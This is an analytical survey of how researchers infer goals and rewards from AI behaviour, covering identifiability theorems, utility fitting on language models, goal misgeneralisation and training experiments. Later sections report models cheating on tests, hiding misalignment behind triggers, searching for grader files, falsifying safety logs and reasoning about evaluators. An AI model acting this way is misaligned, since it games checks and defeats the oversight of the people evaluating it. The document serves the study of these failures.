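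If the robot knows the door is locked and chooses well, this one test separates the B-only function from the other two. Exiting counts against B-only, while going to B counts against the others. But the robot may also go to B because it hasn't noticed the lock.

No arrangement of doors can distinguish the original function from the shaped one, because the difference in return between any two routes out of A is the same under both. Changing the robot's discount factor could distinguish them. At 0.3, the distant goal would be worth only 3 under the original function, and the robot should take the exit, but the shaped rewards in the table would still favour B by 9 to 4.

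Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, report a result from Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. An observer who sees an agent choose optimally under every possible set of rules for how actions lead to results can work out the agent's rewards, except for their scale and an added constant, neither of which affects what is optimal. This result applies to rewards that depend only on the agent's situation, so it does not cover the shaped function, where the reward for arriving somewhere depends on where the robot came from.

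Skalse and Abate describe another way rewards that agree in one environment can disagree in the next. Suppose turning left takes a robot to its charging pad 80 per cent of the time. A reward of 1 for arriving and a reward of 0.8 for turning left then both average 0.8 per left turn. If someone waxes the floor and the turn succeeds only half the time, the reward for arriving averages 0.5, while the reward for turning still averages 0.8. If the robot has an alternative worth 0.6, it should now stop turning left under the first reward but continue under the second. Skalse and Abate find that, under the standard assumptions about agents, this ambiguity does no harm if the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment where she inferred it. They cannot guarantee this for a new environment.

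The harm from ambiguity also depends on how the observer will use the reward. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) start from the set of all rewards that fit the evidence and choose the action whose worst-case loss is smallest. Suppose someone has to programme a second robot to serve the first one's objective after the door is locked, and the only candidates are the original function and B-only. Taking the exit loses 5 if B-only is right, and going to B loses 4 if the original is right. The best compromise is to go to B with probability 5/9, which loses about 2.2 on average whichever candidate is right. With the door open, going to B is best under both candidates, so the ambiguity does no harm.

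### Separating goals from planning

So far the robot has always chosen the best available option. People often don't, and a trained network may not either. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

They show that for any policy, every reward function belongs to some such pair. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. Some of the pairs that fit the robot in room A are these:

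| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| 4 for the exit, 10 for the goal | Takes the best route |
| −4 for the exit, −10 for the goal | Takes the worst route |
| 0 everywhere | Ignores the reward and does what the robot does |
| 1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest immediate reward |

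Locking the door to the goal doesn't reveal the robot's objective either. If the robot then takes the exit, its behaviour also fits a robot that hates the goal and always chooses what it likes least. The planner that ignores reward can have the habit of taking the exit when the door is locked. The problem remains even in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

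This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a machine that serves people's real preferences. The paper applies an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about a machine that knows nothing about the true reward. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best achievable reward by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy and reward function.

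### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us choose between explanations, even though hating everything one does seems needlessly complicated. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

A program for any planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour, including the true pair, becomes a program for the policy when we add one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". Another short instruction turns the policy into the function that gives 1 for whatever the agent does. The last three pairs in the table are therefore at most a few lines longer than the true pair, however short the true pair is. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds almost no length, so the pair with the opposite goal is about as simple as the true one.

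This argument works only if those few instructions are short in the chosen programming language. One could invent a language that encodes the true pair as the single character "0" and everything else as very long strings. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They also make a stronger conjecture, that for people the true pair is much *longer* than the empty ones, so simplicity would count against it. Their argument is qualitative. A true account of someone's planning would have to include all her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and the account would have to include the size of these effects. People also disagree, both between and within cultures,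 about what counts as rational. The conjecture is plausible for people, but there is less reason to believe it of a simple robot, whose whole policy might be "take the best route to the goal". For such a robot, simplicity still gives at most a slight preference for the true pair.

The result is weaker as an argument about what goes on inside a machine. A short program that computes "1 for whatever the robot does" would have to work out the best route to the goal and then reward the robot for taking it. This description still includes the planning but places it inside the reward function, so the length of a description doesn't show where a machine does its planning.

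The reversed signs also matter less for explaining behaviour than for helping someone. A machine that inferred the opposite of a person's goals would be disastrous. But a program that maximises a reward can be the same program as one that minimises a cost, written in different notation. No one would think that two robots had different motives because one programmer wrote "maximise" and "10" where the other wrote "minimise" and "−10".

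Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim that people's goals are unknowable. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations, for example that someone who loses at chess was usually trying to win. Researchers can also examine an AI model's training code and the network itself, which provide information the theorem doesn't cover.

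### A slightly wrong picture of the agent

In practice, observers deal with this problem by assuming a particular planner. Skalse and Abate study the three usual assumptions. One is that the agent is optimal. Another is that it is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that it chooses an action a in situation s with probability

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / (the sum of exp(βQ(s, a′)) over all available actions a′),

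where Q(s, a) is the best return it can expect after taking a, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. The last is maximum causal entropy, under which the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for acting randomly. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the most popular version.

Mistakes can reveal how strongly a robot prefers one option to another. With β = 0.2, a Boltzmann-rational robot in room A goes to B about 73 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the exit. An observer who knows β can work out from these figures that B is worth 5 more than the exit. A perfect robot would always go to B, so the observer could learn only that B is worth more. But an observer who wrongly believes that β is 0.4 will put the difference at 2.5.

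Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inferred reward goes badly wrong. The usual models tolerate some errors, but even a mild error about the discount factor, or about how actions lead to results, can produce a very large error in the reward. For example, if an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and another reward fifty steps away, the distant reward must be about 1.65. An observer who thinks the factor is 0.95 will infer a reward of about 13.

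Psychologists have long found that people don't discount in this regular way. For a trained model, the engineer at least knows the discount factor used in training, but the finished network may not weigh delays by the same factor.

### Known goals and unknown beliefs

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can predict. They assume that the agent maximises an outcome the observer can measure, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was trained.

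The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called old and new. There are five equally common types of patient, whose blood pressure can be at level 0 or level 1. The AI and the observer see each patient's blood pressure and recovery, but not their type.

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers on old treatment | Recovers on new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes |
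| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No | No |

The new treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and the old one 40 per cent, so the AI prefers the new one. Suppose that all patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, and the new treatment cures more of them than the old one does, by a number equal to 20 per cent of all patients. But types 2, 3 and 5 have never been at level 1, so we can't tell from the data how they would respond.

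Bellot and colleagues give two world models the AI might have, both matching the training data exactly. In one, the new treatment would cure types 3 and 5 at level 1 and the old treatment would cure none of the three, so the new treatment wins by 80 per cent to 20. In the other, the old treatment would cure all three and the new one none, so the old treatment wins by 80 to 40. Depending on the untested 60 per cent, the new treatment's lead of 20 points could fall as low as −40 or rise as high as 80. The observer can't rule out either choice, even though she knows exactly what the AI is trying to achieve.

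More relevant experience narrows the range. If 90 per cent of patients had already been at level 1, and their results had given the new treatment a lead of 30 percentage points, measured across all patients, the remaining 10 per cent could change that lead by only 10 points either way. The AI would then certainly choose the new treatment. Observing the AI in several environments can also tighten the bounds. But if the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, behaviour in training rules nothing out.

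The range also widens as the assumptions become more realistic. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's beliefs about the training environment to be slightly wrong, the possible lead ran from −55 to 88 points. They also considered an AI that pursues its own idea of recovery instead of the measured one. An observer who knows nothing about how the two are related can predict nothing. If she knows that at least 90 per cent of measured recoveries also count as recoveries for the AI, the lead lies between −64 and 82. So predicting behaviour reliably in new conditions requires information about the AI's goal, its beliefs and the new conditions.

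Bellot and colleagues use "world model" to mean a mathematical description that tracks an AI's decisions, and they make no claim about the AI's architecture. A correct prediction would therefore support the description, but it would not show that the network contains a model of blood pressure.

### Not identifiable is not the same as not real

Even if a hundred reward functions fit an AI model's behaviour equally well, something inside the model may still play the part of a goal and cause that behaviour. If an observer picks one of the hundred for convenience, that function may be only her summary, but this doesn't rule out such a cause. Similarly, if three people have keys to a shed and the door is open one morning, the open door doesn't show which of them opened it, but one of them may well have done so.

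Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives a case where two causes are certainly real but we can't tell them apart from behaviour. For example, two programs might be learning the route through room B. Each keeps a table with an estimated return for every action and uses its prediction errors to correct the estimates. One receives the shaped rewards and starts with estimates of 0, while the other receives the original rewards but starts with an estimate of 10 for every action in B.

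When they first go from A to B, the first program gets a reward of 9, so its correction is 9. The second gets no reward but arrives somewhere it values at 10, so its correction is 0.9 × 10 = 9. On reaching the goal, the first gets 0 and the second gets 10, as each expected, so neither makes a correction. Wiewiora proves that the updates always match, and that under a broad class of rules for choosing actions no one could tell the programs apart by their behaviour. But reading the code would distinguish them, because one has a bonus and the other has optimistic starting estimates. Removing the bonus would change how the first program learns, and resetting the estimates would change how the second learns, so both are causes by the interventionist test.

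The theorems also can't show that a given network has a true reward function, because Skalse and Abate, like Lazzati and Metelli, begin by assuming that there is one to find. Just as the shed door might have blown open in the wind, a network might work like Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores reward, which produces the same behaviour with no goal. So even if tests behind enough locked doors left only one reward function that fitted the robot's behaviour, the robot might still have only habits.

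## Objectives fitted to trained models, and whether a good fit explains

Despite these limits, researchers have fitted objectives to trained language models, and several of these fits predict new behaviour well. A successful prediction means more when the test is less like the data used for the fit, because predicting a model's answers to more questions of the same kind is much easier than predicting what it will do in a different kind of task.

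### Recovering a reward that researchers already know

One test is to train a model on a known reward, recover a reward from the finished model, and compare the two. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model to write less toxic text (fewer insults and threats), using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. To recover a reward, they had the model turn each text into a list of numbers, then searched for a weighted sum of those numbers that scored non-toxic text above toxic text.

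In the main experiment, they fitted the weights to 1,500 online comments from a labelled dataset, half of them toxic, and tested them on 500 more from the same dataset. They report accuracies of 84 per cent for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. The 84 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with their error analysis, in which the smaller model's reward classified 99 per cent of the non-toxic test comments correctly but only half of the toxic ones. Since the test set contained equal numbers of each, those rates give an overall accuracy of about 75 per cent.

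The comments are also a problem because they stood in for the output of a perfectly trained model. The weights could have learned to detect insults from the labels alone, regardless of what the language model had learned. When Joselowitz and colleagues worked from a 70-million-parameter model whose training had barely reduced its toxicity, the recovered reward did no better than chance.

Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered reward. On a separate set of prompts, the smaller model wrote toxic text 12.4 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning, 6.7 per cent after training on the original reward and 6.2 per cent after training on the recovered one. The recovered reward therefore works about as well as the original for training a new model, but this doesn't show that the two are the same. Eight of the fitted reward functions had similarly high accuracy,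 yet some heavily penalised toxic text and others heavily rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the function that suits her purpose, but it also makes it harder to know which reward shaped the model.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) fitted rewards to the outputs of four models with up to 410 million parameters. For each model, they collected 20,000 pairs of answers, one from before its training against toxicity and one from after, and always treated the later answer as the better one. Their "failure-aware" method gives extra weight to pairs that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. On 10,000 comments from a different source, this method raised accuracy from 77 to 82 per cent.

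They also measured the distance between the fitted reward and the true one. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and fitted rewards of 10, −5 and −5. Subtracting each set's mean and dividing by the sum of the absolute values removes differences of scale, giving (0.5, 0, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.25, −0.25). The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between these, which is 0.5. The fit still predicts every choice correctly if every test pair includes the first answer.

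The results for one model, using one of the two standard fitting methods, show the same gap between predicting and recovering. F1 measures classification accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | F1 (higher is better) | Distance from true reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, with failures found from toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, with failures found from the fit's own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

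In Patel and colleagues' own figures, the version that predicted best was further from the true reward than the standard method, although they write that it came closest. They also prove that extra constraints from failures shrink the set of rewards that fit, and conclude that the distance from the true reward can't increase. That doesn't follow, because the smaller set can exclude the true reward. If a trained model's answer happens to be more toxic than the one from before training, the true reward ranks the pair in the opposite order to the one the method expects. The method would then count the pair as a failure and push the fit away from the true reward. This may be what happened, though they didn't test it.

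### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Nobody wrote a reward function for most of the things a chatbot seems to prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, therefore asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

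P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The fits predicted held-back choices better for larger models. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a book and a book to a parrot, in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three options. Mazeika and colleagues then asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded from these results that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, some of them disturbing. For instance, GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied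 that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model will work for the outcomes it chooses. They repeated the fitting on seven newer models, and the utilities predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. Then they gave each model a writing task and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of other language models compared a piece written for a top-third outcome with one written for a bottom-third outcome, without seeing either outcome.

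Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear gain, and a wider gap in utility didn't help. The models were capable of better writing. When the prompt stressed the importance of a good performance, their work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with work from the ordinary prompt, with clear gains in 25 of the 28 combinations.

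This is strong evidence that the fitted utilities don't work as general incentives. It doesn't show that they are meaningless, since a model might use a ranking when asked to choose but never when writing an essay. It might also not believe that the sponsor is real. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations. In Zhou and Ackerman's own experiment, models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, and their writing won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with responses to a prompt that named no consequence. Training models not to help with harm could explain this without any ranking of outcomes.

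A model can also rank things consistently and still be inconsistent about amounts. If a person would pay 8 dollars for a mug and 5 for a pen, she should be willing to pay 3 to swap the pen for the mug. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' estimates of what people would pay fit together in this way, and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the estimates. Because the models were judging other people's preferences, this result is only an indirect reason to doubt utilities fitted to a model's own choices.

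### Weighing honesty against kindness

Researchers can also begin with a theory of how people choose and estimate its settings for a language model. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, did this with a psychological model of polite speech. In their stories, someone asks what a speaker thought of a cake or a poem, and the language model reads the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars. It then picks one of eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The psychological model scores each phrase by

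U = ω₁ × informativeness + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × self-presentation,

and makes higher-scoring phrases more probable. Informativeness is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true rating, and kindness is the rating she can expect after hearing the phrase. Self-presentation measures how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project.

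Suppose the cake deserves one star and self-presentation carries no weight. "Terrible" makes the listener 90 per cent sure of one star, and her expected rating is 1.1. "Not amazing" makes her 40 per cent sure, and her expected rating is 2. With weights of 0.8 on informativeness and 0.2 on kindness, "terrible" scores 0.14 and "not amazing" scores −0.33. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, they score 0.62 and 0.83, so the speaker should switch to "not amazing".

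Murthy and colleagues fitted the weights to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On held-back answers to the same kinds of story, the mean squared error was 0.03, against 0.06 for random weights. Random weights are a weak baseline, so this shows that the fitted weights carry some information, but not that the theory predicts better than a different one. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's goals, which psychologists chose to describe people, might not be the best ones for describing language models.

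They also fitted the weights throughout eight training runs, covering every combination of two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. Feedback that emphasised accuracy and following instructions led to a higher weight on informativeness than feedback that emphasised harmlessness. The starting model had a larger and more lasting effect than the feedback. Because the researchers varied both themselves, the comparison is evidence that the starting model and the feedback help cause a model's balance between honesty and kindness, which the fitted weights only measure.

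### Scoring how goal-directed behaviour is

Fitting always returns some objective, even for behaviour with no goal behind it. One can instead ask how much better a candidate goal predicts the behaviour than chance does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score for this. For a single decision with n possible actions, it is

score = (largest value, over β, of E[log P_β(action | situation)]) − log(1/n).

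Here P_β is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational agent with the candidate goal would take the action, E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and β is the level of competence that best predicts that behaviour. The subtracted term is the score that random guessing would get.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which gives going towards the cheese a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50, while choosing at random gives log ½, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always got the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that moved at random would score 0.

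A high score means the behaviour is good evidence that the system is optimising the named outcome rather than acting at random. It is weaker evidence of what the goal is, because a mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, much as the bottle cap did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little.

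They also prove that when the means alone determine whether the end follows, a system is at least as goal-directed towards the means as towards the end. If reaching the pad determines whether the charging robot gets charged, its score for reaching the pad is at least as high as its score for charging. So a high score can't show which of the two the robot is pursuing. The score is zero unless the action can affect the outcome, so a positive score does require a causal link from the action to the outcome. But the score doesn't test for a causal link from a goal to the action.

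Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function at random and then finds a near-optimal policy for it. Their goal-directedness score is the probability of the observed policy under the second procedure divided by its probability under the first. In practice, they train a classifier to guess which procedure produced a policy. If the two procedures are equally common and the classifier is 80 per cent confident that the second produced the policy, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

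This worked in small simulated environments, where policies that repeatedly stayed in one place scored low. Xu and Rivera then tried an analogous comparison on the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned some copies using the error on one random word fragment in each text and others using the error on all of them, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their internal activations. The classifier also worked on copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems. Xu and Rivera call the evidence preliminary. The classifier detected a difference in training, but the experiment does not show that the copies trained on single fragments pursued goals more than the others did.

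### Dennett's answer

In all these studies, researchers infer a goal from how well it predicts behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and argued that being predictable in this way is most of what having a goal amounts to. Taking the "intentional stance" towards a system means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In his view, if this predicts the system's behaviour reliably and in rich detail, the system really has those beliefs and desires. Dennett gave the example of a designer who said that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. No line of the program's code stated this, but the description was useful and true.

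In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explained why this doesn't make desires a convenient fiction. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, even if the description gets some items wrong. "It goes to blue things" is shorter than a list of the robot's two hundred routes, and someone who refused to use it would miss a real pattern in the robot's behaviour.

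Philosophers call views of this family interpretationism, and Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have used it to ask what ChatGPT wants. The case for applying it to language models is that we already ascribe desires to people and dogs because doing so makes sense of what they do, without first examining their brains. If "it wants to help the user" makes sense of a chatbot's answers across thousands of unrelated conversations, it would be arbitrary to demand more of the chatbot. But an interpretationist needn't accept every fit, because she looks for the interpretation that makes best sense of everything the system does. Wanting something normally includes making an effort to get it, so Zhou and Ackerman's results count against saying that their models want the outcomes they choose.

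Interpretationism is harder to apply when two fits predict equally well. Suppose a chatbot has only ever had to choose between courteous and insulting replies, and two observers fit different rewards to its choices:

| Fit | Courteous reply | Neutral reply | Insulting reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It likes courtesy" | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "It dislikes insults" | 0 | 0 | −5 |

Both fits put courtesy 5 points above insults, so they predict the same result for every choice so far. An interpretationist can answer that adding a neutral option would distinguish them. A chatbot that likes courtesy should prefer courteous replies to neutral ones, while one that only dislikes insults should have no preference between the two.

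Dennett accepted that two interpretations might remain equally good even after every such test, and held that there would then be no deeper fact about which desires the system really had. This is reasonable for desires, but it can't be the whole truth about causes, because Wiewiora's two learning programs behave identically for different reasons, and anyone who reads the code can tell them apart. Dennett could reply that the code shows how a program is built, not which desires it has. That reply preserves his account of desire, but it concedes that a perfect fit may not identify the cause of the behaviour.

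### Do such desires cause anything?

Critics object that desires of this kind cause nothing. If the chatbot's desire for courtesy is just a pattern in its behaviour, then "it was courteous because it wanted to be" explains one reply by citing a pattern that includes that reply. The desire would be like trait fitness, which statisticalists say explains changes without causing them. Neither table affects the chatbot's next reply, just as the observer's note didn't affect the charging robot.

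Another version of the objection is that the network's parameters and activations are enough to produce every reply, so a desire causes none of them. This argument proves too much, since it would also imply that air pressure never causes a balloon to burst, because the motions of the air molecules are enough to burst it.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered a way to keep such explanations without treating the higher-level property as a further cause of the same kind. Suppose a sealed glass flask cracks because the water inside is boiling. The direct cause was a particular molecule striking the glass hard enough to break a bond, but the boiling ensured that some molecule or other would do so. Jackson and Pettit say that the water's temperature "programs for" the cause, much as a computer program ensures that suitable physical events happen in the machine without being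 one of those events. Their explanation also includes a fact that a description of the collision leaves out, which is that another molecule would probably have cracked the flask if that one had missed.

A chatbot's preference for courtesy could explain its polite replies in the same way. The preference might ensure that some combination of activations favours a polite reply, whatever the topic and wording. This explanation would hold whether the network represented courtesy as a goal or had a large collection of polite habits, so we can't use it to determine which is true.

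This account handles the two fits better than the alternatives. It explains past replies using only what both tables share, the preference for courteous replies over insulting ones. "It likes courtesy" and "it dislikes insults" each add a claim about neutral replies that the explanation has not needed so far. If the chatbot later treats neutral and courteous replies alike but still avoids insults, adding "it dislikes insults" to the explanation would be justified.

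However, the preference must ensure the result across a range of conditions, and high accuracy on held-back data shows only that it does so across a narrow range. Mazeika and colleagues' utilities may explain a model's answers to forced choices in this way, but Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that the utilities explain its effort at writing. The explanation can also become trivial. If "it prefers courtesy" means only that something in the network makes the model courteous, then the preference ensures by definition that such a thing is present. The boiling-water explanation avoids this problem because a thermometer can measure the water's temperature before the flask cracks. Researchers would likewise need evidence of the preference from the model's training or from inside the network, independent of the replies it is supposed to explain.

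## Experiments that change the training or the model's beliefs

Researchers can get independent evidence of what drives a model's replies by changing a supposed cause and checking whether the model then behaves differently. They can change what the model learns from during training, or change what it believes about reward afterwards.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the CoinRun agents that Ringer later wrote about. The agents earned reward only for reaching a coin, which in training always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents usually still ran to the right-hand end. This ruled out "it goes to the coin", one of the descriptions that had fitted every training run. "It goes to the wall" was still possible, but the paper reports further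 experiments that favoured "it goes right". The researchers also found that the critic, which estimates the return, had learned to value a place while the policy had learned a direction, even though both had trained on the same rewards.

An agent can also collect coins without aiming for them, so a fairly high success rate is poor evidence that it was aiming for them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment, in which an agent trained in the standard way got the randomly placed coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent.

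Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in a different proportion of levels for each. They found that doing this in 2 per cent of levels was enough to make the agents much better at going to the coin. Suppose an agent always runs right, otherwise plays perfectly, and hits a randomly placed coin 55 per cent of the time. In a hundred levels, two of them with randomly placed coins, it collects 98 + (2 × 0.55) = 99.1 coins on average, while an agent that goes to the coin collects 100. So a difference of less than 1 per cent in average reward can greatly change what an agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also learned to find it elsewhere.

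These agents all had the same reward function, but their levels differed, as did the scores they could earn by running right. The scores don't always determine what an agent learns, though. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Following colour and following shape earned exactly the same reward in training, so the reward can't explain why the agent followed colour. The explanation must lie in the network, the learning method or the images.

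An agent can also learn to pursue a means to reward as if it were the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game in which only opening chests earned reward and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When they later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

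### The same answers with different instructions

Researchers can train language models on identical answers and change only the instructions that precede them. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inoculation Prompting* with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, but its update has the same form as a policy-gradient step in which every training answer's reward exceeds the baseline by the same amount.

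In one experiment, researchers trained copies of the small language model Qwen 2 on Python problems paired only with cheating answers. If the test checked that doubling 3 gives 6, for example, the answer would simply return 6. Some copies saw only the problems and answers, while others also saw an instruction to write code that passed only the given test. When all the copies were later tested without the instruction, those that had trained with it cheated less and wrote more correct programs than the others. The researchers tried four versions of the instruction, and with two of them the model did better than it had before training.

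Instructions that had nothing to do with cheating worked much worse, so the change of prompt between training and testing doesn't by itself explain the result. The instruction to cheat was absent from the test, so it could affect the model's behaviour there only through the parameters. The instruction was a structuring cause, in Dretske's sense, of how the model later responded to ordinary problems.

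One explanation is that the instruction makes the training updates smaller, because the model already cheats more often. If a model can either cheat or write a correct program, and a single number sets the probability p of cheating, the gradient for a cheating answer is 1 − p. If the instruction raises the rate of cheating from 10 to 90 per cent, the gradient falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the update is a ninth of the size. Wichers and colleagues found some support for this explanation. In four of the five cases they examined, instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

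In the fifth case, the Qwen 2 experiment, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, yet training with them still reduced its cheating. Smaller updates therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model may instead have learned to cheat when told to, in which case the habit remains and something in a later prompt could trigger it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, warn that common interventions can hide misaligned behaviour behind triggers of this kind.

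Small changes in the wording of a training instruction can also affect what a model learns. Wichers and colleagues trained another model to agree with users whose solutions to maths problems were always right, which also taught it to agree with users who were wrong. Adding the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this side effect. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective, although the training answers were the same.

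In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so an instruction would also change which answers get scored. Wichers and colleagues left that case to later work. Their experiments support the narrower claim that the answers training reinforces don't by themselves determine what a model learns from them. Reward determines which answers training reinforces, so it can be a cause of the model's later behaviour even though its effect also depends on other conditions.

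### Models that write about their graders

A language model may also learn about the process that scores it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies this in the company's o3 model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the paper's terms, a model is "metagaming" when it reasons about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, like a player in a role-playing game who uses knowledge her character doesn't have.

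During part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the model increasingly wrote that it might be in a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. In such tests, the share of samples in which it wrote this rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose in tests of engineering ability. The model wrote about reward more often and searched more often for files that might contain a grader. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

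The effect of this reasoning on the model's behaviour is less clear. The model used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever was judging it. In one test, it filled in a private survey and then had to give a safety board a copy. As training went on, the model wrote more about who might be checking, but by the end it falsified the copy about as often as it had at the start.

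Training between the last of these stages and the released o3 had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In a test where a high score would stop the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. The two rates moved together in both tests, but that doesn't show that one caused the other to change. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that in the first test the model may have become honest for good reasons, or may only have stopped writing its metagaming down.

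Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding tool, and in about 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

### Teaching opposite beliefs about the grader

To find out whether a model's beliefs about a grader affect its behaviour, researchers have to change those beliefs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, did this to measure how strongly a model seeks reward (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They used several checkpoints of o3, which are copies saved at different points in the same run of reinforcement learning.

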